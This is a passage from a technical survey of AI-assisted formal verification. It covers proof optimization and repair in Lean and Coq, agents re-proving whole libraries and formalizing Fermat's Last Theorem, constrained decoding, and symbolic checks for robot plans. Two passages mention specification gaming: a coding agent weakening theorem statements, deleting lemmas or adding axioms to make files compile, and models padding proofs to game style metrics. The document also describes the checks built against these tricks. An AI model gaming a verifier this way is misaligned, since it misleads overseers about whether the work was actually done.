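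Both figures can be true because averaging percentages gives quick proofs as much weight as slow ones. Suppose one proof goes from 20 seconds to 10, and another from 1 second to 4. The average saving is 3.5 seconds, but the percentage changes are −50% and +300%, which average to +125%. For someone checking a whole library, the total time matters more.

When Lu and colleagues' system favoured strategies that had previously reduced checking time, checking time fell by an average of 30%. Gu and colleagues also got rid of the slow cases by minimizing heartbeats, Lean's measure of computing work, instead of proof length.

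A system can also optimize several things at once. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, score each proof by

*S* = (*L* + *H* + *C*) / 3,

where *L* is the percentage cut in length, *H* is the percentage cut in heartbeats, and *C* is the percentage of required Lean versions that accept the proof. Their system follows the same loop as the plan editor. It accepts a new proof only if the statement is unchanged, every required version accepts it and *S* rises by more than 0.02 points.

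Across 60 problems, the average score was 82.18. Every final proof passed on every required version, so *C* was always 100, and *L* and *H* together must have averaged about 73%. Because the score combines *L* and *H*, the loop can accept a slower proof if it is sufficiently shorter.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the language model, which ran for 48 hours on four graphics processors. A program without a learned model then tried standard simplifications for about two hours. It improved 28 of the proofs but raised the average score by only 0.11 points.

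### Repairing proofs after an update

The short proof of the sum formula refers by name to `Nat.mul_add`, the library's rule for multiplying out a bracket, so it stops working if a later version of Lean renames that rule. The longer proof still checks because it leaves the algebra to `ring`. The theorem is still true, so a model can read the error message, look up the new name and try again.

A change to a definition can be more serious, because it can make the theorem false, and then no new proof can repair it. Suppose someone redefines `sumTo` to add only the numbers below *n*. For *n* = 1, the sum is now 0, but the formula requires twice the sum to be 2. As with a Dafny contract, a person rather than the repair model should decide whether to restore the old definition or change the formula to *n*(*n* − 1).

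Lean and Mathlib change almost weekly, and routine updates break many proofs. Language models often suggest names that no longer exist because their training data is older than the latest release. Lu and colleagues took 194 miniF2F proofs that worked in Lean 4.19 and tested them without repairs in later versions. By version 4.29, 140 of the original proofs still worked, compared with 161 of those shortened by ProofOptimizer and 166 of those shortened by Lean Refactor. Shorter proofs may have fewer steps that can break. On PutnamBench, however, the original proofs broke less often than the shortened ones, so length alone doesn't predict whether a proof will keep working.

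One remedy is to tell the model which techniques work in which version. Lu and colleagues label their strategies with this information, and showing the model only compatible strategies produced the shortest proofs in four of six tests. Milikic and colleagues require each proof to pass on several versions from the start, which avoids some later repairs, though a new release can still break a proof.

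Repairs can also make proofs longer. When ProofOptimizer's attempts to shorten miniF2F proofs failed, Gu and colleagues had another model try to fix them. It succeeded 62% of the time, but even after an automatic clean-up, only 4.8% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best proof already found. Sampling new attempts worked better than repairing failed ones.

### Proving every lemma in a library

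Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested whether a general coding agent could rebuild the proofs of whole libraries. Their system, Aria, runs Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. For three existing Coq libraries, they deleted the proof of each lemma, kept its statement and asked the agent to write a new proof. For a Lean version of one library, they also gave the agent lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean. The agent had no access to the internet or version history, so it couldn't look up the original proofs.

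If Coq rejects an attempt, Aria returns the line that failed, the error message and the goal at that point. It also stops any tactic that runs for more than five minutes. The agent can try up to 30 times, and it remembers its earlier attempts. It proved every lemma:

| Library | Lemmas | Proved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs | 4,257 | 79.2% |
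| RustBelt, safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries | 217 | 73% |
| reglang, a theory of regular languages | 318 | 75.5% |
| Three files from the Lean version of Iris | 72 | 90.3% |

Earlier language-model provers had proved only about one in eight of the reglang lemmas. Kan and colleagues attribute Aria's better results to the freedom they gave the agent, since earlier systems followed a fixed strategy, such as predicting one tactic at a time. But Aria also used a much stronger model, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The model clearly matters, because in the same system the open model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas in a file of short proofs but often failed on lemmas that needed more than about fifty lines.

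The agent may have seen the original Coq proofs during training, but Kan and colleagues say that the agent's proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. The Lean lemmas are a better test because no Lean proofs of them existed, although similar Coq proofs did. Every proof passed the kernel's check, whether or not the agent had memorized it.

However, people had already done an important part of the work by choosing the definitions and breaking each library into lemmas, so removing the proofs left a very detailed outline. The Lean files divide their material into 72 lemmas, while the corresponding Coq files use 49. The agent's first attempts succeeded less often on the Coq lemmas (75.5%), and Kan and colleagues conclude that smaller lemmas make the agent's task easier.

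As in program repair, the agent could cheat by weakening a statement. It could also delete a difficult lemma, and the file would still compile. Aria therefore checks that each lemma is still present and unchanged, and it blocks new axioms, new imports and `Admitted`, Coq's equivalent of `sorry`.

### Formalizing very long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. The agents wrote everything else, following Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published account of Wiles's argument.

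Some early attempts failed because, according to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can use a statement while other agents are still working on its proof, just as the last line of the `sumTo` outline uses `step` and `factor` before they are proved. The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

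Agents could waste days building on a false intermediate statement, although it couldn't lead to a false final theorem because it would stay unproved and leave a gap. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. They also caught planning errors. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that its proof needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which was expected to take months.

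The agents made these mistakes themselves, but Anthropic points out that formalization may also catch errors in published proofs. Human experts can overlook a small gap, or see how to fix it and read on, whereas a kernel rejects the proof until someone fills the gap. A finished formalization therefore shows that the theorem is true, but does not show that every step of the original proof was correct.

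Some published proofs are so long that they are very hard to check by hand. One example is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that gives a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Scientific American, the proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. A contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thought that formalizing it would suit AI, because its arguments need less advanced machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem, but that it was too long for people to formalize.

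### Proofs that people can read and maintain

A kernel doesn't check whether a proof is clear. Anthropic acknowledges that its Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, compiled and checked the proof. He told Anthropic that such proofs are now robust enough to build on. He also thinks that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. These views are compatible because mathematicians can use a theorem in other proofs even if nobody learns anything from its proof.

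Some unreadable proofs are also fragile. In one of Aria's examples, the agent wrote a separate `done` command for each of a long series of routine goals. If an update adds or removes one of those goals, the proof may break. Aria gives the proof to another agent, which revises it for conciseness, clarity and robustness. Here it replaced the repeated commands with one that clears all the routine goals, however many there are. Coq checks every revision, and if the proof still falls short on style after two rounds, Aria keeps the correct proof it already has.

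Good proof style is hard to measure. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) train models to shorten a proof, reduce the number of library results it names, or increase its modularity, which is roughly the number of separate subproofs. The short proof of the sum formula scores better on length, while the longer one with `step` and `factor` scores better on modularity and shows more clearly why the formula holds. Such measures are also easy to game. In their earlier paper, Ahuja and colleagues warned that a model could score well on structure by adding intermediate facts that the proof never uses. *ImProver 2* filters out some of these tricks, but its metrics have not been tested against the preferences of proof library maintainers.

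## Restricting what a language model can write

Constrained decoding blocks each invalid token before the model can write it, whereas a checker that runs on a finished plan or program can only accept or reject it.

### Masking, step by step

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding program picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. To keep the text within a grammar, the program does more work before each pick:

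1. A parser reads the text so far, the prefix.
2. For each token, the parser works out whether the prefix plus that token could still grow into a valid string.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is the masking step.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.
5. It repeats these steps, and lets the model stop only when the text is already a valid string.

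Write *p*(*t* | *s*) for the model's probability of token *t* after prefix *s*, and *A*(*s*) for the set of allowed tokens. Masking picks an allowed token *t* with probability

*q*(*t* | *s*) = *p*(*t* | *s*) / Σ *p*(*u* | *s*), where the sum runs over all *u* in *A*(*s*).

Suppose the courier's grammar allows "Go to room 1" and "Go to room 2". After "Go to room", the model gives "2" a probability of 60%, "1" a probability of 20%, and words that fit neither line a combined 20%. Masking removes those words and raises "2" to 75% and "1" to 25%.

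The proof that the result is valid is also by induction, and *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) sets it out. The invariant is that the text written so far can still be extended to a valid string. This is true of the empty text, every allowed token preserves it, and the model can stop only when the text is itself a valid string.

An ordinary parser can't do step 2 because it only checks finished text. It rejects `(1 + 2`, although a closing bracket would complete the expression.

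### Conditions for a valid result

The prefix test has to be exact, and it can err in two ways. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls a test sound if every prefix it accepts can be completed into a valid string, and complete if it accepts every such prefix. An unsound test lets the model write prefixes that have no valid completion, so the program has to backtrack or give up. If the program also checks the finished text, it still never returns an invalid string, and the error only wastes time. An incomplete test prevents the model from writing some valid strings, and no later check can recover them. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, a test can be both sound and complete.

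Generation must also run to the end. The invariant ensures only that the text *can* become valid, so generation that stops at a token limit may leave `(1 + 2`. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) stopped models after 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds on each programming task. With constraints on, the small model Gemma 2 2B ran out of tokens in 3.4% of cases on one benchmark and out of time in 3.0%, while without constraints it almost never did either.

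Finally, the parser has to match the model's tokens to the grammar's symbols, but the two rarely start and end in the same places. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. A model may write `b` and `v` as separate tokens. The parser can't advance until the operator is complete, so a second component, the lexer, has to record that three operators are still possible and that the next letter must be `a`, `l` or `o`. Numbers cause a similar problem. After `1+2`, the 2 may be the complete number or the start of 221, and the program has to allow for both.

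### Valid strings with the wrong probabilities

Even with an exact test, masking changes how often the model produces each valid string. Take a grammar for strings of five bits in which a leading 0 may be followed only by 0s. It allows 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model picks every bit at random, so that each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The natural target is the model's own distribution, restricted to valid strings and rescaled:

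*P*(*x* | valid) = *P*(*x*) / (total probability of all valid strings) = (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17.

With masking, both 0 and 1 are allowed as the first bit, so the model picks 0 half the time. If it does, the mask forces the remaining bits to be 0. The string 00000 therefore appears half the time instead of 1 time in 17, and each of the other strings appears 1 time in 32.

The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid string, but ignores how likely it is to do so. Let *c*(*s*) be the probability that the model, writing freely after prefix *s*, ends up with a valid string. The correct probability of the next token *t* is proportional to *p*(*t* | *s*) × *c*(*st*):

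| First bit | Model's probability | Chance that the other four bits are valid | Product | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16/17 |

Masking in effect rounds every value of *c* above zero up to 1.

Li, Li and Li (2025) give an example of this from real code in *AdapTrack*. They asked a model for the function that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. Without masking, the model's first choice was `matrix_rank` (57.44%), which that version no longer has, followed by the correct `linalg.matrix_rank` (19.21%). The unrelated `matrix_power` had only 0.20%. Under masking, the model usually began with `matrix`, which the mask allowed because several existing functions start that way. After `matrix_`, the mask blocked `rank`, so the model had to write something else. As a result, it wrote `matrix_power`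 57.70% of the time. That function exists, so it satisfies the constraint, but it doesn't compute the rank.

### Correcting the probabilities

The simplest remedy is to let the model write freely and throw away invalid results. This gives exactly the right distribution, but it can be very slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) drew 500 test files for the SQLite database from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and only 2 fitted the grammar.

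Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates *c* from the samples it generates. Its algorithm, ASAp, first assumes that every unexplored prefix is certain to end in a valid text, then lowers the estimate whenever it reaches a blocked branch. In the five-bit example, it produces 00000 with probability 1/2 until the first time it follows the 0 branch to the end. After that, its probabilities are correct. Longer texts have far more branches, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to discover each error before it can avoid it, and that the number of errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the estimates can take thousands of samples to start converging.

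AdapTrack uses the same estimates but applies them to the text it is currently writing, by going back. Suppose it has picked 0 as the first bit. It finds that a 1 can't follow, so the correct probability of that first 0, as far as it can tell, falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It keeps the 0 with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 and otherwise switches to 1. Each further 0 exposes another blocked branch, and the estimate falls to 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17. The chance that the first 0 survives to the end is

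1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17,

which is exactly right. In general, the proof covers only the branches that the program has explored, since it treats the rest as fully valid.

Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on TensorFlow library functions whose names became longer in version 2. In one case, a model with 6.7 billion parameters produced the right function name 10.98% of the time with masking and 50.60% with AdapTrack. The gains were smaller on code from GitHub, for example from 29.8% to 41.4%. AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than masking when the old names were valid and 60% more often when they weren't.

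Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues correct the distribution by repeated revision, with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from a string *w* that masking produced. At each step, it cuts the string at some point, rewrites the rest with masking and decides whether to keep the result, *w*′. In the simplest version, which rewrites the whole string, it accepts *w*′ with probability

min(1, *P*(*w*′)*q*(*w*) / (*P*(*w*)*q*(*w*′))),

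where *P* is the model's own probability and *q* is the probability under masking. A string that masking favours too much is therefore easy to leave and hard to enter. In the five-bit example, the program always accepts a move from 00000 to another string, but accepts a move back only 1 time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step and 6.9% after five, compared with the correct 5.9%. Every string along the way is valid, so the program can stop at any time.

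Each step takes up to one full generation. After ten steps on a set of bit-vector problems (small expressions over binary numbers), the simplest version of the method was about five times closer to the target than masking was. A testing tool reached 33.7% of SQLite's branches when it started from 100 test files produced by the method, compared with 28.3% when it started from files produced by masking.

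Özgü and colleagues avoid the repeated work by training a small model to predict *c*. They let the language model write 1,000 texts without constraints, label each by whether it fits the grammar, and record the states of the parser and lexer at every token. The small model learns to use these states and the next token to estimate the chance of a valid ending. During generation, their system, SHIM, multiplies each allowed token's probability by that estimate. A bad estimate can make the output less natural but not invalid, because the mask still blocks every forbidden token.

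They compared the methods on 14 bit-vector grammars. They measured distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)), where *P* is the correct distribution and *Q* the method's. It is zero when the two are equal, and about 0.47 for masking in the five-bit example, using natural logarithms. These are the averages:

| Method | Distance from the correct distribution | Seconds per output |
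|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

The last version was even faster than masking, probably because it avoided long detours. Fitting the small model takes at most five minutes, but it has to be repeated for every new grammar or language model. The gains were also less consistent on database queries. Of the four queries Özgü and colleagues tried, plain masking stayed closest to the target on the only one that joined tables.

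All three teams found that ASAp, with a realistic number of samples, was often further from the target than the masking it was meant to correct. Of the other methods, SHIM suits cases where many requests share one grammar, while AdapTrack needs no training and can handle a constraint that changes with every request. The Markov chain is slower (2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM in a small trial by Özgü and colleagues), but running it for more steps always brings it closer to the target on average.

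Preserving the model's distribution helps only if that distribution favors good outputs. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the distribution by training the model on its own masked outputs. The reward is higher when the output is likely given the input and when the input is easy to reconstruct from the output. Across three tasks, such as finding names in text, this training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over masking and always picking the most likely token. It did not slow generation. Training with either half of the reward alone sometimes made the model worse than no training.

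### From grammar to types and meaning

A grammar catches few of the mistakes that models make in code. In tests by Mündler and colleagues, only 6% of compilation errors in TypeScript programs were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that takes text.

Their system blocks such errors during generation. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` needs text. This could still become valid if the model next writes `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. To check for such continuations, the system searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From "number", the operation `.toString` leads to a function that returns text, and calling that function leads to "text". The system therefore allows `.toString`, but it blocks a comma or closing bracket straight after `num` because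 the argument would still be a number.

This test is too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. When Mündler and colleagues tried that, every task exceeded five minutes. Instead, the program picks one token, tests it, and picks again if it fails. With Gemma 2 2B, the first pick passed 99.4% of the time. The median task took 39% longer than without constraints on the HumanEval benchmark and 52% longer on MBPP.

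When models wrote or translated programs, type constraints removed 75% of compilation errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Perfect syntax constraints would have removed 9% and 5%. A program with correct types can still compute the wrong answer, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% of its previous value for new programs and 5.0% for translations. It rose by 37% when models repaired programs that didn't compile.

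ChopChop, a system by Nagy and colleagues, lets users add constraints on what a program means. One of their examples asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After `1+2`, ChopChop allows another 2, because the text can still become `1+221`. It blocks a plus sign, because that would make 2, an even number, one of the numbers in the sum. To decide whether to allow a token, ChopChop builds a description of every program that could begin with the text so far plus that token. There are infinitely many, so the description contains loops, much as a grammar describes infinitely many sentences with a few rules. User-written functions then remove the programs that break a constraint. If none are left, ChopChop blocks the token.

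The same method can force a model to write a program equivalent to a reference implementation. The user supplies rewriting rules, such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, and a compact data structure called an e-graph stores the programs that the rules can produce from the reference. The prefix test is sound and complete for this kind of equivalence. However, the rules become part of the trusted base, and the method blocks a faster algorithm, even a correct one, if the rules cannot derive it from the reference. Such changes still need a separate proof of equivalence.

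Many other properties have no exact test. Even when it is easy to check whether a finished program has a property, it can be undecidable whether any completion of a partial program has it, meaning that no algorithm answers the question in every case. The designer must then choose which error to allow. For TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues chose a sound test that rejects some valid programs, while Nagy and colleagues chose a complete one that lets some dead ends through.

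### When constraints make code worse

Biagiola and colleagues tested six models with the type constraints of Mündler and colleagues and found that the models usually solved fewer problems with the constraints than without. The share of HumanEval problems solved fell from 82.3% to 72.3% for Qwen2.5 32B, and from 35.7% to 32.0% for the much weaker Gemma 2 2B. In the few settings where unconstrained generation wasn't clearly better, the difference was not statistically significant.

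The main cause was valid code that the constraints forbade. In one task, a model would have called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. The type test didn't support calls to functions defined later, so it blocked the rest of the name after `is`. The model instead wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. Of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the constraints, the type test would have rejected 982, or 23%.

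The earlier study reported gains with the same constraints because it used them differently. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraints and applied them only to a second attempt at the others. They did this to make up for the TypeScript features that their test lacked, but it is also a sensible way to use an incomplete constraint, because it leaves programs that already compile unchanged.

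To separate the effect of incompleteness, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, where the prefix test can be complete for syntax. They then removed small features from the grammar. The table shows how often the models produced exactly the required document:

| Model | No constraints | Complete grammar | No space allowed before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
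| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model a lot but didn't help the strongest, since that model almost never made syntax errors. When spaces were banned, the strongest model nearly always ran out of time or tokens, even though every document can be written without them. Banning comments made no difference. The harm depends on how strongly a model tends to write what the constraint forbids, which a designer can't easily guess from the grammar.

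Correcting the probabilities recovers only part of the lost accuracy. When Li and colleagues combined AdapTrack with the type constraints, StarCoder2 7B solved 54.4% of the MBPP problems on its first attempt, compared with 52.1% with masking and 56.7% without constraints. Training the model to avoid forbidden features also narrows the gap. After Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B this way, it scored 77.6% on HumanEval with constraints, compared with 82.0% without them.

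Biagiola and colleagues recommend putting soundness before completeness because a sound constraint guarantees its results, but their own experiments support the opposite priority. A complete but unsound test, followed by a check of the finished program, gives the same guarantee without forbidding any valid code. It leads to more dead ends, however, so a sound test may still be better for properties where dead ends are common.

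These experiments used open models with 2 to 80 billion parameters. Stronger models make fewer errors in common languages, so constraints probably help them little there. Constraints are more likely to help with unusual formats and with rules that change from one request to the next.

### Offering a planner only possible actions

Planning has such rules, because the set of possible actions changes with every step. A fixed grammar would let the courier write "Go to room 2" at any time. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) instead compute the mask from the current state. Their program lists the actions whose preconditions hold and allows only tokens that continue one of their names. When an action is complete, the program updates the state with the action's effects and makes a new list. By induction, every complete action in the plan is possible at its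 step. The guarantee holds in the real world only if the domain model is right and the robot perceived its starting state correctly.

A plan made of possible actions may still never reach the goal. The courier robot could drive between the depot and room 1 forever without breaking a rule. Masking can also make a plan longer. Suppose the model starts writing the six-step plan that skips the badge. After four steps, the robot is in room 1 without a badge, and the model writes "Go to room". The mask blocks "2" and leaves only "1", so the next step sends the robot to the room it is already in. The robot still has to go back for the badge, as in LPG's repair of the same plan, and the wasted step brings the total to nine, one more than in the planner's original plan. As with `matrix_power`, the mistake came before the token that the mask blocked.

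A mask could prevent this by blocking every action after which the goal cannot be reached, or cannot be reached within seven steps. But the program would then have to decide whether a suitable plan exists from the state each possible action leads to, which is the planning problem itself.

Albinhassan and colleagues therefore combine the mask with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of partial plans and extends the branches that look best according to the language model and the results so far. It scores each candidate plan by whether it reaches the goal and, if not, by its length and an estimate of the remaining distance. They tested the parts separately on household tasks in two simulators, with the same 27-billion-parameter model and the same description of the starting state:

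| Method | Tasks solved in VirtualHome | Tasks solved in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Model alone, with extended reasoning | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Mask only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Mask and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, where successful plans had no more than eight actions, either the mask or the search was enough on its own. ALFWorld tasks needed up to 30 actions. On these, the mask alone often produced actions that were possible but didn't help complete the task, and the search alone had to consider many impossible actions. Combining the two also used fewer tokens than searching without the mask.

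If the search uses up its budget without finding a plan that reaches the goal, it returns its best candidate, so the system still has to check that the plan reaches the goal before acting on it. The experiment also doesn't show that these tasks need a language model for planning, since a classical planner could start from the same domain model and state.

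## Turning symbolic steps into robot motion

A plan checker treats "load parcel 1" as a complete step, but a robot also has to choose where to stand, how to grip the parcel and which path its arm should follow. Any of these choices can fail even when the plan is valid. Blocking actions that the domain model rules out while a learned model writes the plan doesn't prevent these failures, because a parcel can be available according to the domain model and still be out of the robot's reach.

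### Task and motion planning

Task and motion planning treats the sequence of steps and the physical choices within them as one problem. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that the two are connected because how a robot grasps an object affects whether it can later carry and place it. Suppose the courier grips parcel 1 from above and then has to slide it onto a low shelf in room 1. Its hand doesn't fit under the shelf above, so "unload parcel 1" has no feasible motion. The symbolic plan can stay the same, but the courier has to grip the parcel from the side in step 2.

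Planners differ in when they check for such problems. According to *A Meta-Engine Framework for Interleaved Task and Motion Planning using Topological Refinements* (2024), some call a motion planner after every symbolic action, which is slow. Others finish a symbolic plan as if every movement were possible, then test the movements. A failed test can rule out many other plans that would fail for the same reason.

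*Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) gives an example in which a robot has to look at the coloured side of a block, which it can see only while holding the block. The symbolic rules let it look without picking the block up, and most candidate plans did so because picking it up seemed to bring no advantage. The motion optimizer gave these plans an infinite cost, so the search moved on to plans in which the robot grasps the block first.

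Without this kind of feedback, a robot can complete many steps of a task and still fail to finish it. In experiments with a system called Text2Motion, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that methods without geometric planning completed many sub-goals but very few whole tasks. They could complete early steps in ways that made later ones impossible.

### The skill contract

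A learned skill is a neural controller for one kind of step, such as picking up an object. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) trains each skill from demonstrations to achieve its step's effects when started in a state where the step's preconditions hold. If skills always did this, every valid plan would succeed when executed.

To state the condition exactly, let *x* be a physical state, which includes the position of the robot and of every object, and let *α*(*x*) be the set of atoms that are true in it. A skill for action *a* meets its contract if, whenever pre(*a*) ⊆ *α*(*x*), running it from *x* ends in a state *x*′ with

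*α*(*x*′) = (*α*(*x*) − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

The right-hand side is the STRIPS rule for the next symbolic state. If the planner's description of the starting state is correct and every skill meets its contract, then by induction the symbolic and physical states agree after every step. A valid plan then reaches its goal in the real world too.

These requirements are hard for a neural network to meet. The skill has to work from every state in which the precondition holds, including states unlike any in its training data. It must also leave unchanged every fact that the domain model doesn't list as an effect.

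A skill can also end in a state from which the next skill can't start. "Robot in room 1" is true anywhere in the room, so the driving skill may stop just inside the door, but the unloading skill works only within half a metre of the table. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015) gives the test for whether one skill can follow another: the second must be able to start from every state in which the first may end. An engineer could fix the mismatch here by making the driving skill stop beside the table, or by adding "robot beside table" to the domain model so that the planner has to arrange it.

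Engineers can rarely prove that a learned skill meets its contract for every arrangement of objects, but robots can test parts of the contract as they work.

### NS-VLA: testing the gripper before the next step

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds symbolic steps to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. A fixed grammar splits an instruction such as "put the bowl in the drawer and close it" into three steps: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer, close the drawer. A pointer marks the current step, which the network receives along with the whole instruction.

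The pointer advances only if two tests pass. A small neural classifier must judge that the step is more likely finished than not, and a symbolic test called the gate must confirm it from the state of the gripper. Let *κ* be 1 if the last command closed the gripper and 0 if it opened it, and let *w* be the gap between the fingers. The robot counts as holding something when

*κ* = 1 and *w* > *w*_min.

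Fingers that close on air fail this test because they meet. The gate depends on the type of step:

| Step | The gate passes when |
|---|---|
| Pick up | the robot is holding something |
| Place, turn on, turn off | the gripper is open, and the robot held something earlier in the step |
| Open, close, push | always |

Zhu and colleagues prove that, whatever the network has learned, the pointer takes the steps in order and leaves each one only after its gate has passed. The last step has no gate because the pointer never leaves it. The proof doesn't cover what happens to the bowl. For example, the gate for "pick up the bowl" also passes if the robot is holding a mug. The gate for "place" passes if the bowl slips out halfway and the gripper then opens, so only the classifier can catch that mistake.

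In 500 trials of long simulated tasks, the gate made the pointer much more accurate. When the pointer advanced, the robot had completed the step, or did so soon afterwards, 68.2% of the time with the gate and 23.2% without it. But the gate raised the share of tasks completed only from 39.0% to 40.6%. The network always receives the whole instruction, so it can probably often continue correctly when the pointer is wrong.

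Zhu and colleagues also compared NS-VLA with VLA-Adapter, the network it builds on. Both learned from five demonstrations per simulated task:

| Test | VLA-Adapter | NS-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, four sets of simulated tasks | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| The set with long tasks | 29.3% | 42.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus, with changes to lighting, wording, camera position and so on | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| Real robot arm, 100 trials each | 40% | 60% |

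Much of NS-VLA's lead over VLA-Adapter in simulation comes from one failed training run. Of three VLA-Adapter models trained on the long tasks, one solved none and the others solved 42.5% and 45.5%. The LIBERO-Plus comparison used the failed model for long tasks. On the 900 variants of shorter tasks, VLA-Adapter solved 545 and NS-VLA solved 542. NS-VLA seems to cope better with changes to long tasks. It solved 47.1% of those variants, while one of the working VLA-Adapter models solved 31.2%.

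NS-VLA was also trained through practice in simulation, which raised its success on long tasks from 28.2% to 40.6%. On the real arm, its lead was as large on simple picking tasks as on tasks that combine picking and placing. The pointer and gate have no role in a one-step plan, so they can't explain the lead on simple picking. The gate's clearest benefit is a more reliable record of the robot's progress, which a person or another program could use to monitor the robot.

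### Rules for the whole path

The skill contract covers only the states in which a skill starts and stops, so a courier that knocks someone over on the way to room 1 can still satisfy it. Writing rules about the journey requires a language that describes movement over time.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes one such language, signal temporal logic. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, for example *d* ≥ 0.5, where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. The formula □*φ* means that *φ* is true at every moment, and ◇*φ* means that it is true at some moment. Either can be limited to a period. With time in seconds, for example, □₍₀,₅₎*φ* means that *φ* is true throughout the next five seconds.

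Each formula also has a robustness score *ρ*, which measures how far a path is from violating the formula. For *d* ≥ *c*, the score is *d* − *c*. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" the higher. A negative score means the path violates the formula.

Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, learned a formula of this kind from recordings of people steering robots among pedestrians. Every recording showed acceptable driving, so they created bad examples by altering the recordings, then searched for a formula that separated the two groups. The result has 17 conditions, all of which must hold at every moment. Six limit the robot's own motion, such as its speed and steering, and the rest mostly set minimum distances and times to collision. Three of the conditions are

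□(*d* ≥ 0.483) ∧ □(*n* ≥ 3 ∨ *d* ≥ 0.6) ∧ □(*t* ≥ 0.422),

where *n* is the number of people nearby and *t* is the time in seconds before the robot would hit a pedestrian. The middle condition requires a distance of 60 cm unless at least three people are nearby.

Suppose a path comes within 0.55 m of the only person in a corridor, and *t* never falls below 2. The three scores are then 0.067, −0.05 and 1.578. The lowest is negative, so the path fails. With four people nearby, the second score rises to 1 and the same path passes. The people who steered the robots presumably accepted smaller gaps in crowds, and the formula reflects this.

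### EvoPlan: checking the route and replanning

EvoPlan uses the formula as follows:

1. A language model proposes a plan and repairs it until VAL accepts it.
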